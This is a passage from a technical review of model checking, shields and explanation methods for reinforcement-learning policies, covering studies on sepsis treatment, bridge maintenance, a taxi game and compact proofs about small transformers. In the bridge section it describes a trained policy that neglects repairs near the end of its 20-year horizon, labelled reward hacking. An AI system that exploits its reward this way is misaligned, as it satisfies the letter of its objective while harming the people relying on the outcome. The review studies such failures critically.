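The policy's optimal performance favours this explanation over a crude habit of repeating the last dose. The policy can reach every state, so a bad choice in any of them would reduce the survival probability, although an error in a rarely visited state might not show in four decimal places. The policy must therefore choose an optimal action in almost every state. Repeating the last dose could achieve this only if it happened to be the best treatment in the model.

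When a patient moves to a new state, the feature records the average previous dose of the patients in that cluster, not the dose the policy has just given.

### A test that separates dose from condition

To find out whether the policy follows past doses, an experiment would have to vary the dose while the patient's condition stays the same. Gross did not run one, but COOL-MC could be used for it as follows:

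1. Make five copies of each patient state, one for each level of fluid the policy could have given in the previous step. This gives about 3,600 states.
2. Keep the other 46 features and the transition probabilities the same in all five copies, but set the dose feature to the amount the policy actually gave.
3. Rebuild the chain and compute the survival probability.

The previous dose has no effect on outcomes in this model, so the limits are still 0.633 and 0.8751. A policy that responds to the patient's condition would keep the probability near 0.8751. A fall in the probability would mean that the policy depends on the previous dose, either as a habit or as a way to recognise states.

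Comparing the five copies of each state could distinguish between these possibilities. If the policy has learned a habit, its chosen dose should rise steadily with the previous dose. If it uses the previous dose to recognise states, its choices should vary with no clear pattern.

Some of the copies might describe patients who could not exist. The researchers could avoid this by using only doses from the individual records behind each cluster, since patients with similar conditions may have received different doses.

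Even if the policy's dependence on past doses were confirmed, it could be reasonable, because a doctor also needs to know how much fluid a patient has had. It would be a fault if the policy kept repeating a dose after the patient's condition had changed.

### Three bridges and a false date

The bridge-maintenance study does include an experiment of this kind. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent) and starts at 7 or better. Every year, the policy chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The bridges share a budget of 10 units, renewed every four years. For each year without a failure, the policy earns a reward of 1 minus one twelfth of what it spent that year.

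The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, but the chain for the main query has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and COOL-MC built and checked it in 51 seconds. Under the policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55 per cent. Gross calls this slightly above the optimum, but the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero. Gross invented many of the transition probabilities, so the result is not evidence about real bridges.

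Several experiments changed the policy's observations or actions and repeated the query:

| Change | Probability of a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 3.55% |
| Policy sees bridge 1's condition only as one of three levels | 3.54% |
| Policy performs major repairs wherever it would replace a bridge | 3.55% |
| Policy always observes one of the last four years | 7.54% |

The last result is the most important. Gross replaced years 0, 4, 8 and 12 with year 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 with year 17, and so on, so that the policy always acted as if the 20 years were almost over. This more than doubled the probability of failure. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to neglect the bridges near the end, because failures after year 20 carry no penalty.

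This is better evidence than a ranking because it shows what happens when one input changes while the bridges behave as before. The experiment also kept the false year consistent with the policy's other time input, which counts the years within each budget period. The policy might simply be badly trained for the final years, but the action labels could show whether it spends less on repairs when it observes a late year.

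Gross calls the behaviour reward hacking. The strategy is sensible for the reward as written, so the fault lies in the training problem, which ends after 20 years even though real bridges have to last longer.

Another experiment is harder to interpret. Gross fixed the policy's count of years within the budget period at each of its four values, without changing the calendar year to match, so most of the resulting observations could never occur. The probability of running out of money varied by a factor of more than 30 but never exceeded 0.0005 per cent. Each run took 30 to 42 minutes, compared with about a minute for the original policy.

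### Does the policy neglect bridge 3?

The anomaly Gross emphasises most is a bias towards bridge 1. This finding comes from gradients, which, like Jacobian maps, measure sensitivity to tiny changes. The condition of bridge 1 scores 2.09 on average over all reachable states, compared with 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3.

Gross also looked at states where one bridge was in poor condition and the other two were not. When bridge 1 was the worst, its condition ranked first among the seven inputs. But bridge 1's condition still ranked first when bridge 2 was the worst, and bridge 3's condition ranked only sixth when that bridge was the worst.

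These scores don't show that bridge 3 receives too little maintenance. The policy's most common action, chosen in a third of all states, is minor repairs to bridges 1 and 2 and major repairs to bridge 3. If a policy routinely makes major repairs to bridge 3, its actions need to depend less on that bridge's condition. The bridges also differ in the model, so treating them equally may not be the best strategy.

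The table above gives another reason for caution. Bridge 1's condition has the highest gradient of the three, but reducing it to three levels hardly affected safety. A small change in an input can greatly change the network's scores without changing its action, or change the action without making failure more likely.

A model checker could test the claim of neglect directly by computing each bridge's probability of failure. Gross reports only the probability that at least one bridge fails. If bridge 3 turned out to be the one that usually fails, the gradient scores would suggest a reason, and retraining the policy could show whether that reason is correct.

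### Policies that behave identically

Feature importance describes one network, and another network with the same behaviour may have a different ranking. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) tested whether it also occurs in policies. The test used a game in which a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Storm computed an optimal policy, and 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned to imitate it from the same data.

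COOL-MC then built the induced chain for each network. Of the 100 chains, 82 were identical, so these networks visited the same states, chose the same actions there, and completed the five jobs with certainty. No PCTL query about the five jobs could distinguish them. But their gradient-based rankings of the ten features often differed. Only 21 networks are listed as sharing a ranking with another network, which suggests about 70 different rankings among the 82.

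The differences between the listed rankings are mostly small. For example, fuel always ranks second or third, and the number of completed jobs ranks between sixth and eighth. The top feature in all 21 cases is "done", which is strange because it presumably records whether the game has ended and so would have the same value whenever the taxi has a decision to make. A gradient can be large even for an input that does not vary across those decisions.

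Gross and colleagues then took five networks with identical chains but different rankings and gave them more jobs to complete. These are the probabilities of completing all the jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

Verification on five jobs did not reveal these differences. Like the CoinRun results, this supports looking inside a network. But the experiment doesn't show that the rankings could have predicted which networks would fail. Gross and colleagues did not test whether networks with the same ranking fail in the same way, or which features accounted for the differences.

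The five networks can also be combined into a smaller model that allows, in each state, any action that at least one of them would choose. This model has 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model, and still contains a policy that completes all ten jobs with certainty. A simple majority vote among the networks failed from eight jobs onwards, so the model checker was needed to find the right choices.

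In the sepsis study, the figure of 93.4 per cent may therefore be specific to one training run. Another network with the same survival probability of 0.8751 might rely more on blood pressure. The choice between the two networks could matter for patients whom the model does not represent. Training several sepsis networks and comparing their rankings would show whether the dose's importance comes from the task or from chance.

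### Neurons that are active together

The methods so far assign importance to inputs. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the model checker to choose the states in which to study a network's neurons:

1. Build the induced chain for a safety property and collect its states.
2. Run the network on each state and record how active every neuron is, including the input neurons.
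3. Compute the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons. This produces a graph in which the neurons are the nodes and the correlations are the weights of the links.
4. Rank the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to neurons with strong links to other high-scoring neurons. A second algorithm sorts the neurons into communities with strong links among themselves.

The result describes the network's activity in the part of the environment that matters for the property, so Gross and Spieker call it a semi-global explanation. In the taxi game, they compared the states for completing one job with those for completing two. The 50 highest-ranked neurons differed, but the communities overlapped by about 97 per cent. They also compared states in which the choice of action matters a lot with the other states, and the overlap was 93 per cent. They therefore found little evidence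 that different parts of the network handle different situations.

For the task of completing two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Pruning them reduced the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. Gross and Spieker infer that the taxi then picks one of the four destinations at random. Since the policy always takes the same action in the same state, it seems more likely that the taxi always drives to the same destination, which is correct a quarter of the time.

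The results for one job are less reliable because they come from only 12 states, and correlations over so few points are often strong by chance. If the neurons' activities were random numbers, about one pair of neurons in twenty would have a correlation above 0.58 or below −0.58.

One of the top-ranked inputs for one job was the horizontal position of the passenger's destination, which is constant during the first job. The correlation between a neuron and a constant input is undefined, so this result must come from states recorded when the job was complete or from how the software handles undefined correlations. Pruning this input together with fuel and the number of completed jobs reduced the probability of success to zero. But as the four-state example showed, removing a constant can break a policy that gets no information from it. Gross and Spieker don't report what happens when they prune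 low-ranked inputs, so it isn't clear that the ranking picked out the important ones.

### Verification without a written model

All of these studies need a model of the environment with its transition probabilities. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from recorded runs instead. It uses CAPS, an explanation method that groups similar states into clusters, gives each cluster a short description such as "near the start", and draws arrows for the moves between clusters. A person can read the resulting graph, and Storm can check it.

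The transition probabilities are the frequencies in the recorded data. A second network, the risk critic, learns to estimate how much harm is likely to follow from each state and action, and clusters with a high estimate count as unsafe. Storm then checks whether the agent has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without passing through an unsafe cluster. If not, it returns a sequence of clusters as a counterexample.

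Such a counterexample does not prove that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues say it makes this certain. Clusters can add impossible runs to the model, as Jin and colleagues' grid cells did. For example, one run might go from cluster A to the left side of cluster B, and another from the right side of B into danger. The graph would then contain a path from A to danger that the agent can never take.

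They are more careful about the opposite result. If Storm finds no violation, the recorded runs may simply have missed it, so a search for failures begins:

1. Choose the recorded states with the highest estimated risk as starting points.
2. Let the policy act, and use five further networks to judge how familiar each situation is. These networks learned from the recorded data, and strong disagreement between them suggests that the situation is new.
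3. If the situation is familiar, alter the state slightly to make it more unusual.
4. Report a violation if the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulated insulin-dosing task, Dosing. Le and colleagues gave the search a budget of 100 episodes and ran it even when Storm had already found violations. They compared it with a search that looks only for unfamiliar states and with DRLFuzz, which looks for risky states without considering whether the data already covers them.

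Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The combined search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either alternative. In Dosing, DRLFuzz found the most, with 100, but their average distance from the recorded data was 5.8, compared with more than 49 for the combined search. The combined search's violations were more varied than DRLFuzz's in Dosing but less varied in both navigation tasks. DRLFuzz was the fastest overall.

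These counts don't measure how often the agent fails in normal use, because the search starts from risky states and alters them. The agent may never reach some of the altered states. The published algorithm also relies on the risk critic's predictions to identify violations, and doesn't confirm that a collision or an unsafe glucose level follows.

### How much the readable graph contributes

To test the value of CAPS, Le and colleagues replaced it with K-means, a standard clustering method that takes no account of the policy's actions. They also measured how often the action assigned to a cluster matched the policy's real action:

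| Task | Match with CAPS | Match with K-means | Violations found by Storm with K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% | 2 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 0 |
| Dosing | 37% | 25% | 0 |

CAPS was better in every task, and Storm found more violations with it. But in Dosing, the readable graph shows the wrong action for almost two-thirds of the clusters. It would often mislead a person trying to understand the policy, and a model checker using it would check a system that differs greatly from the real one.

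The comparison also does not show how much the graph helps the search. The risk critic learns from individual recorded steps and could guide a search without any clusters, but none of the reported comparisons leaves out the graph.

Another experiment shows that Storm can miss many violations here. Le and colleagues added a shield that hands control to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

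They nevertheless state a theorem that the whole procedure misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster marked as risky, that the risk critic is nearly correct for every state and action, and that the familiarity check misses a new situation with probability at most δ. The experiments don't establish any of these assumptions. The bound is also the same after one episode of search as after a million, even though a single episode could easily miss the only dangerous region.

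## Can a verifier's verdict be explained?

A verifier's verdict can be correct and still be of little help to an engineer. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.001 at every step, and the specification allows an eventual breakdown with probability at most 0.5. The counterexample is a set of runs, one in which the machine breaks down at step 1, one in which it breaks down at step 2, and so on. The set needs 693 runs to exceed the limit, although they all show the same fault. Shields have a similar problem. A shield is usually a table of the permitted actions in each state, and the table for one simulated highway has 232,216 entries.

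Researchers have tried to make a verifier's results readable with small decision trees, formal definitions of causes, and explanations written by a language model. The best of these explanations match the verifier's result exactly. They show why an action is unsafe in a model of the environment, but not why the policy would choose it.

### Small trees from large counterexamples

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, studied models that leave some choices open, such as which user of a shared resource acts next. A counterexample for such a model can be a policy for making these choices that leads to an error with too high a probability. The policy may cover a huge number of states, so they compress it into a decision tree:

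1. Compute a policy that reaches the error with almost the highest possible probability. Where several actions are equally good, keep them all.
2. Simulate 10,000 runs that reach the error. The share of these runs that pass through a state is an estimate of the state's importance.
3. Train a tree to separate the actions the policy takes from those it doesn't, and repeat each state in the training data in proportion to its importance.
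4. Prune the tree as far as possible while keeping the probability of reaching the error within 1 per cent of the best value.

In the sepsis example, with death as the error, the worst policy picks a1. The patient then dies with probability 0.68, and runs that pass through state 1 contribute 0.08 of this. The importance of state 1 is therefore 0.08 / 0.68, or about 0.12, while state 0 has an importance of 1. Unlike VIPER's weights, this measure does not reflect whether a choice matters.

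| Model | States in the model | States in the policy | Nodes in the tree | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor trading shares | 35,893 | 28,151 | 27 | 0.89% |
| Choice of network addresses | 89,586 | 60,463 | 7 | 0.11% |
| Two users sharing two resources | about 10¹³ | 1,894 | 19 | 0.69% |

The last model did not fit in memory, so the program explored only the parts that simulations had marked as relevant.

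The small trees helped to locate faults. In the address model, devices choose their own network addresses, and the error is a conflict that nobody resolves. Brázdil and colleagues could see from the seven-node tree that this happens when a device detects the conflict too late. In the tree for the shared resources, they found a command that sometimes grants a user access when it should not. The violation occurs only after a later command, so an engineer who looked only at the last step of a failing run would have missed the fault.

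A trained policy leaves no choices open, so there is no worst-case policy to compress. Engineers could still compute each state's importance in the induced Markov chain and train a decision tree on the policy's own actions in the states that failing runs pass through.

### How a cause differs from a counterexample

A counterexample is evidence that a specification fails. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work on causes in verification, distinguishes having this evidence from understanding why the specification fails, which requires knowing a cause. The survey describes two main ways of defining a cause.

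Counterfactual definitions of cause build on work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an event is a cause of the failure if both occurred and changing the event would have prevented the failure. The event must also include nothing that isn't needed to meet these conditions.

Probability-raising definitions require the cause to come before the effect and make it more likely, that is, Pr(effect | cause) > Pr(effect). The time condition is necessary because the inequality is symmetric, so if smoke makes fire more likely, fire also makes smoke more likely.

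Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, extend this second idea to MDPs. A set of states is a cause only if reaching it raises the probability of the effect under every policy that can reach it. The sepsis example shows how demanding this is:

| Policy | Probability of death | Probability of death after reaching state 1 |
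|---|---|---|
| Picks a0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Picks a1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Reaching state 1 raises the probability of death under a0 but lowers it under a1, so state 1 is not a cause of death in the MDP as a whole. It is a cause in the chain induced by the policy that picks a0. Every patient who dies there passes through state 1, although only a fifth of the patients who reach it die.

The policy that picks a1 has a counterexample but no cause of this kind. The counterexample is its two fatal runs, whose combined probability exceeds the limit of 0.65. State 0 cannot be a cause because every run starts there, and state 1 cannot be one because reaching it makes death less likely. The choice of a1 doesn't qualify either, because the policy always makes that choice, so observing it doesn't change the probability of death. To show that the choice is to blame, an engineer has to compare the policy with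 one that picks a0, under which the probability of death falls from 0.68 to 0.14.

Baier and colleagues also distinguish strict causes, in which every state raises the probability of the effect, from global causes, in which the set as a whole raises it but individual states need not. In one of their examples, a third of all runs reach a state c₁ from which the effect is certain, and another third reach c₂, from which it has probability 1/4. The overall probability is 1/2, and it rises to 5/8 for runs that reach either state. The pair is therefore a global cause, even though reaching c₂ makes the effect less likely. An engineer who wants a list of states to avoid needs a strict cause. Programs can also check strict causes more quickly.

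*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) identifies which states on a single failing run could have changed the outcome. The method makes each state on the run repeat its original move, except for a chosen set of states that may move differently. A state is responsible if adding it to some such set makes it possible to avoid the failure. In the paper's example, the run goes through s₀, s₂ and s₄ before failing. Letting s₄ move differently doesn't help, because failure is inevitable from there, but letting s₂ move differently allows the system to avoid failure forever.

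Each state then gets a score based on the Shapley value, the game-theory formula behind SHAP. The score can rank states, but it doesn't show how to repair the system. Suppose a car crashes after two decisions to keep its speed. Each decision scores 1/2 whether braking at either point would have prevented the crash or the car would have had to brake at both.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) assigns scores to actors that control groups of states. In a traffic model, these scores could separate the policy's responsibility from that of other drivers.

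*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* gives a method for computing the smallest change of actions that would have led to a better outcome, which is a more direct guide to repair. The method bounds each transition probability separately, so its worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce. As a result, it may change more actions than necessary.

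### Risk and the shield

A shield's verdict concerns actions that the policy has not yet taken. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain these verdicts with a series of trees. They first define two kinds of risk over the next h steps:

- The risk of a state, risk(s, h), is the probability of violating the specification within h steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible.
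- The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities: risk(s, a, h) = Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1).

The user sets a threshold ε, and an action is safe if its risk is at most ε. This puts every state into one of four categories. In the sepsis example, with death as the violation, a horizon of at least two steps and a threshold of 0.15, they are as follows:

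| Category | Definition | Example | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | every action is safe | survival | every action |
| Critical | some actions are safe and some are not | state 0, where a0 has a risk of 0.14 and a1 of 0.68 | only a0 |
| Dangerous | no action is safe, but no violation has occurred | state 1, where the only action has a risk of 0.2 | the least risky action |
| Unsafe | a violation has occurred | death | nothing |

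A shield's threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over a run. Suppose an agent can wait without any risk or take a shortcut that ends in an accident with probability 0.05 and otherwise brings it back to the same state. A shield with a threshold of 0.075 permits the shortcut every time. The probability of an accident within 20 attempts is 64 per cent. A threshold of zero avoids this problem if the model is correct.

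### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The shield does not allow the agent to keep its speed, and an operator wants to know why.

1. The level 1 tree sorts all states into the four categories. The distance of 4 metres is between 3 and 10 metres, so the state is critical and some actions are too risky.
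2. A level 2 tree covers the states in one leaf of the level 1 tree and shows which actions the shield permits in them. Here it permits only braking, because the distance is less than 5 metres. At a greater distance, the agent could also keep its speed.
3. A level 3 tree shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent takes only the safest actions from then on. If the agent keeps its speed, it moves to position 5. Even if it then brakes, it hits the obstacle within two more steps.

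The level 3 tree, called an execution tree, is a counterexample. A program collects the most probable failing runs until their total probability exceeds the threshold, then merges the steps they share. In a frozen lake game, for example, the tree for a blocked move north contains runs with a total probability of 0.08, just above the threshold of 0.075.

Because the program stops as soon as the total passes the threshold, the tree proves that an action is too risky but not how risky it is. The tree for an action with a risk of 0.9 could also add up to 0.08. A single failing run is enough when the threshold is zero, but a higher threshold may require hundreds of runs, as in the case of the machine that breaks down. Rieder and colleagues report no sizes or computing times for these trees.

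### How small the trees are

The tests covered the frozen lake, a highway on which the agent must keep 20 metres from other cars, and an aircraft that has to taxi along a centre line. The level 1 and level 2 trees match the shield exactly, so they do not have the fidelity problem of a surrogate policy. These are the sizes for the highway and the aircraft, with trees measured in nodes:

| Task | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees, average |
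|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. For the largest shield, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table. Splitting the tree into levels helps much more in the two tasks with variable speed than in the others, and even there the averages can be misleading. With two lanes and variable speed, one of the level 2 trees has 81 nodes. An operator who needs both that tree and the level 1 tree has to work with 90 nodes, compared with 113 for the single tree. For three lanes and variable speed, the paper's appendix also gives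 different sizes, with almost 70 nodes for level 1 and an average of 36 for level 2.

The trees are small partly because people supplied useful features, such as the distance to the nearest hole in the ice or the distance left before the car has to brake. Rieder and colleagues note that one more feature of this kind would make the largest highway tree much smaller, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They leave the automatic search for such features to future work.

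Computing a highway shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, and learning a tree took between 1.3 and 17.4 seconds. This is fast enough for a review after the event but too slow for a driver, though engineers could prepare the level 2 trees in advance.

Nobody has tested the explanations on people. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and mention a user study as future work.

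An exact explanation of the shield can also be wrong about the world. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the agent crashed a few times while training with the shield, although the threshold was zero. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to inaccuracies in the environment model. In those cases, the trees would have explained clearly and faithfully why the shield classified an action as safe, even though the action was dangerous.

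### Is this the first framework of its kind?

Rieder and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their framework is the first to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong and Verma and colleagues' racing program, both from 2018, were already readable policies with proofs. Rieder and colleagues cite Bastani's work and a 2019 paper, *MoËT*, which describes its approach as "interpretable and verifiable reinforcement learning".

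A narrower claim of novelty is more plausible, because Rieder and colleagues keep the neural network and explain the restrictions on it, whereas the earlier methods replace the network with something readable. Their explanation in levels also seems to be new for shields.

The drawback of keeping the network is that its decisions remain unexplained. In the example, the trees show why the agent is not allowed to keep its speed, but not why the network chose that action. In a safe state, the shield permits every action, so the trees don't explain the agent's choice. A shielded CoinRun agent could have an accurate explanation for every jump that the shield blocks, but none of these explanations would show that the agent is heading for the wall instead of the coin.

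### Explanations from a language model

Another earlier combination of explanation and verification uses a language model. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain violations that a model checker had found, and then checked its proposed repairs:

1. Build the policy's induced chain and compute the probability of a violation with Storm.
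2. Find every state in which the policy's action can lead directly to a violation.
3. Give the language model a description of the environment, the state and the action, and ask what went wrong.
4. Replace the policy's action in that state with the one the language model proposes.
5. Rebuild the chain and compute the probability again.

The test used a cleaning robot in an environment that Gross and Spieker had kept private, so it could not have been in the language model's training data. In one example, the robot leaves a dirty room. The language model replies that nobody else was cleaning the room and that the robot should have cleaned it.

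They compared two ways of describing the environment, in plain English and in the code of the formal model. As a baseline, they replaced each faulty action with the policy's own second choice. These are the probabilities of each violation:

| Violation | Original policy | Second choice | Language model, plain English | Language model, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery runs out | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
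| Wrong use of the charger | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Wrong change of room | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idling at the wrong time | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

The model checker's part of this process is reliable. It computes the exact effect of each repair in the model, including when the language model's advice more than doubled the probability of idling at the wrong time. An engineer can reject that repair without knowing why the advice was bad. But each figure covers only one kind of violation, and a repair that saves the battery could make another violation more likely.

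A lower probability in the second check shows that the new action is better, but not that the stated reason is true. On three of the four violations, the policy's second choice, which came with no reason, did as well as the language model with the plain description. The language model could recommend charging because the next room is blocked, when the real problem is an almost empty battery, and the repaired policy would still pass the check.

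Gross and Spieker themselves read the first 44 explanations for the empty battery and judged about three quarters of them correct, meaning that both the reason and the proposed action made sense. They acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the description. With a description written specifically for the battery problem, the probability of running out fell to 0.265 rather than 0.406.

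The method can repair only the last action before a violation. This may be why the battery still runs out so often, since a robot that passes the charger too early may have no good choice left. The method would also miss faults like the one in the resource-sharing protocol, where the faulty command came before the final step.

GPT-4 Turbo received only the environment, the state and the action, so its answer can explain why the action was a mistake but not what led the policy to choose it. A newer language model might give better reasons, but it would still need information about the policy's network to explain that choice.

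Engineers could test part of such a reason by turning it into a rule. If the language model's explanation is that the battery runs out because the robot cleans when its charge is low, they can make the robot charge in every low-battery state and run the query again. A large drop in the probability of an empty battery would support the diagnosis across all those states. To find out whether the policy doesn't use the battery level or responds to it wrongly, they would have to vary that input and observe which actions the policy selects.

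## Can knowledge of a network's inner workings support a proof?

Knowing a network's algorithm can make a proof about the network much shorter. Researchers have shown this for tiny networks that do simple calculations, although the shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. Others use verifiers to check claims about a network's internals. None of the proofs described below concerns a reinforcement-learning policy, but researchers have used experiments to find plans and goals inside some game-playing agents.

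### How an explanation lets a prover skip cases

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross (not the Gross of the COOL-MC studies), Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this brute-force approach quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

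The network has one attention head, a component that divides its attention among the numbers in the input. Gross and colleagues examined the network's weights and found a simple algorithm in which the head gives larger numbers much more attention and then copies the numbers that received the most. When a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.44 relative to the others. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

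A simplified version shows how this helps a prover. Suppose the score for each possible answer is its share of the attention, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. If the largest number is 12 and the other three are all 11, the score for 12 is 3.44/6.44 = 0.534 and the score for 11 is 3/6.44 = 0.466, so the correct answer leads by 0.068. Every other input with a maximum of 12 gives a larger lead, and the same pattern holds for other maxima, so the prover needs only 64 checks, one for each possible maximum.

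Real networks do not follow the algorithm exactly. If the parts the explanation leaves out can change the lead by at most 0.05, the 64 checks still prove the network is always right. If they can change it by 0.1, the hardest case fails for every maximum above zero, so a proof with one check per maximum guarantees almost nothing.

The prover can repair the proof by treating the hardest case separately. The next-hardest inputs, such as 12, 11, 11 and 10, give a lead of 0.25, so a second check for each maximum covers all the other inputs. Only 252 inputs remain unproved, and the guaranteed accuracy is above 99.99 per cent. With an unexplained error of 0.3, this proof would fail as well, and the prover would have to distinguish more cases.

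A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee here but cannot produce a false proof, because the proof allows for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out.

### How much accuracy the short proofs lose

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights and tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks:

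| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared quantities | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two numbers, with cruder approximations of two components | about 4 million | 0.0003% |

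The proof with three numbers relies on a mathematical property of these networks that lets it check simpler inputs. To prove that the network answers 12 for the input 12, 5, 9, 7, it is enough to check inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one other number in the remaining positions, such as 12, 5, 5, 7 and 12, 9, 9, 7. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

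The proofs with two numbers need the whole explanation. They group together all numbers well below the maximum, and count an input as wrong if the network might fail for any number in that group.

The correction in the fourth row reduces the kind of overestimate seen in the example of the vehicle and the ditch. Here it arises when the prover bounds two parts of the network separately, although both depend on the same quantity. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of that quantity from one part to the other before bounding them, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

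More accurate explanations also tended to give better guarantees. The explanation treats attention as depending on a single pattern, which dominates more in some networks than in others. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter in networks where the pattern dominated more. Even in the clearest case, though, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks.

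The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The network computes attention by multiplying several matrices. A simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. Approximating each matrix before the multiplication would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, but that would give up the worst-case guarantee.

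High accuracy can still be a weak guarantee for a policy. If a policy chooses correctly 95.3 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes only 38 per cent of 20-step runs without a mistake. The method can use scores other than accuracy, such as whether a shield would permit the chosen action, but an engineer would still need a model of the environment to find out how often the policy reaches the unproved states.

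### Using proofs to compare explanations

The length and strength of a proof can also show how good an explanation is. Researchers already knew that small networks use Fourier transforms to do the clock-face addition described earlier, but they could describe what one layer did only by running it on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that this layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose width and height depend on the network's weights.

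This explanation makes a proof possible because the curve's slope is limited, which limits each rectangle's error. The prover can bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. However, the standard of success was low, since Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if the possible error is smaller than the average size of the quantity the layer computes.

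Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to predict the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. Two earlier groups had proposed different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines elements of both, and turned all three explanations into proofs.

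One program builds an idealised network from the explanation, computes how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and no score in the real network differs by more than 2, the right answer leads by at least 1 in the real network.

Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and ran three times as fast as brute force. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete for that 45 per cent. A weak guarantee for the other networks doesn't refute the explanation, because the prover's bounds may be loose.

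*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations of a network's mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But so far a person has had to write a new proof for each task, and every task has had a known right answer for each input.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that seems to produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, they hold the rest of the network at fixed values, which they call patching, and check whether the output stays about the same, usually on a sample of inputs.

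Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural-network verifier to prove two stronger properties:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's for every input in small regions around chosen images.
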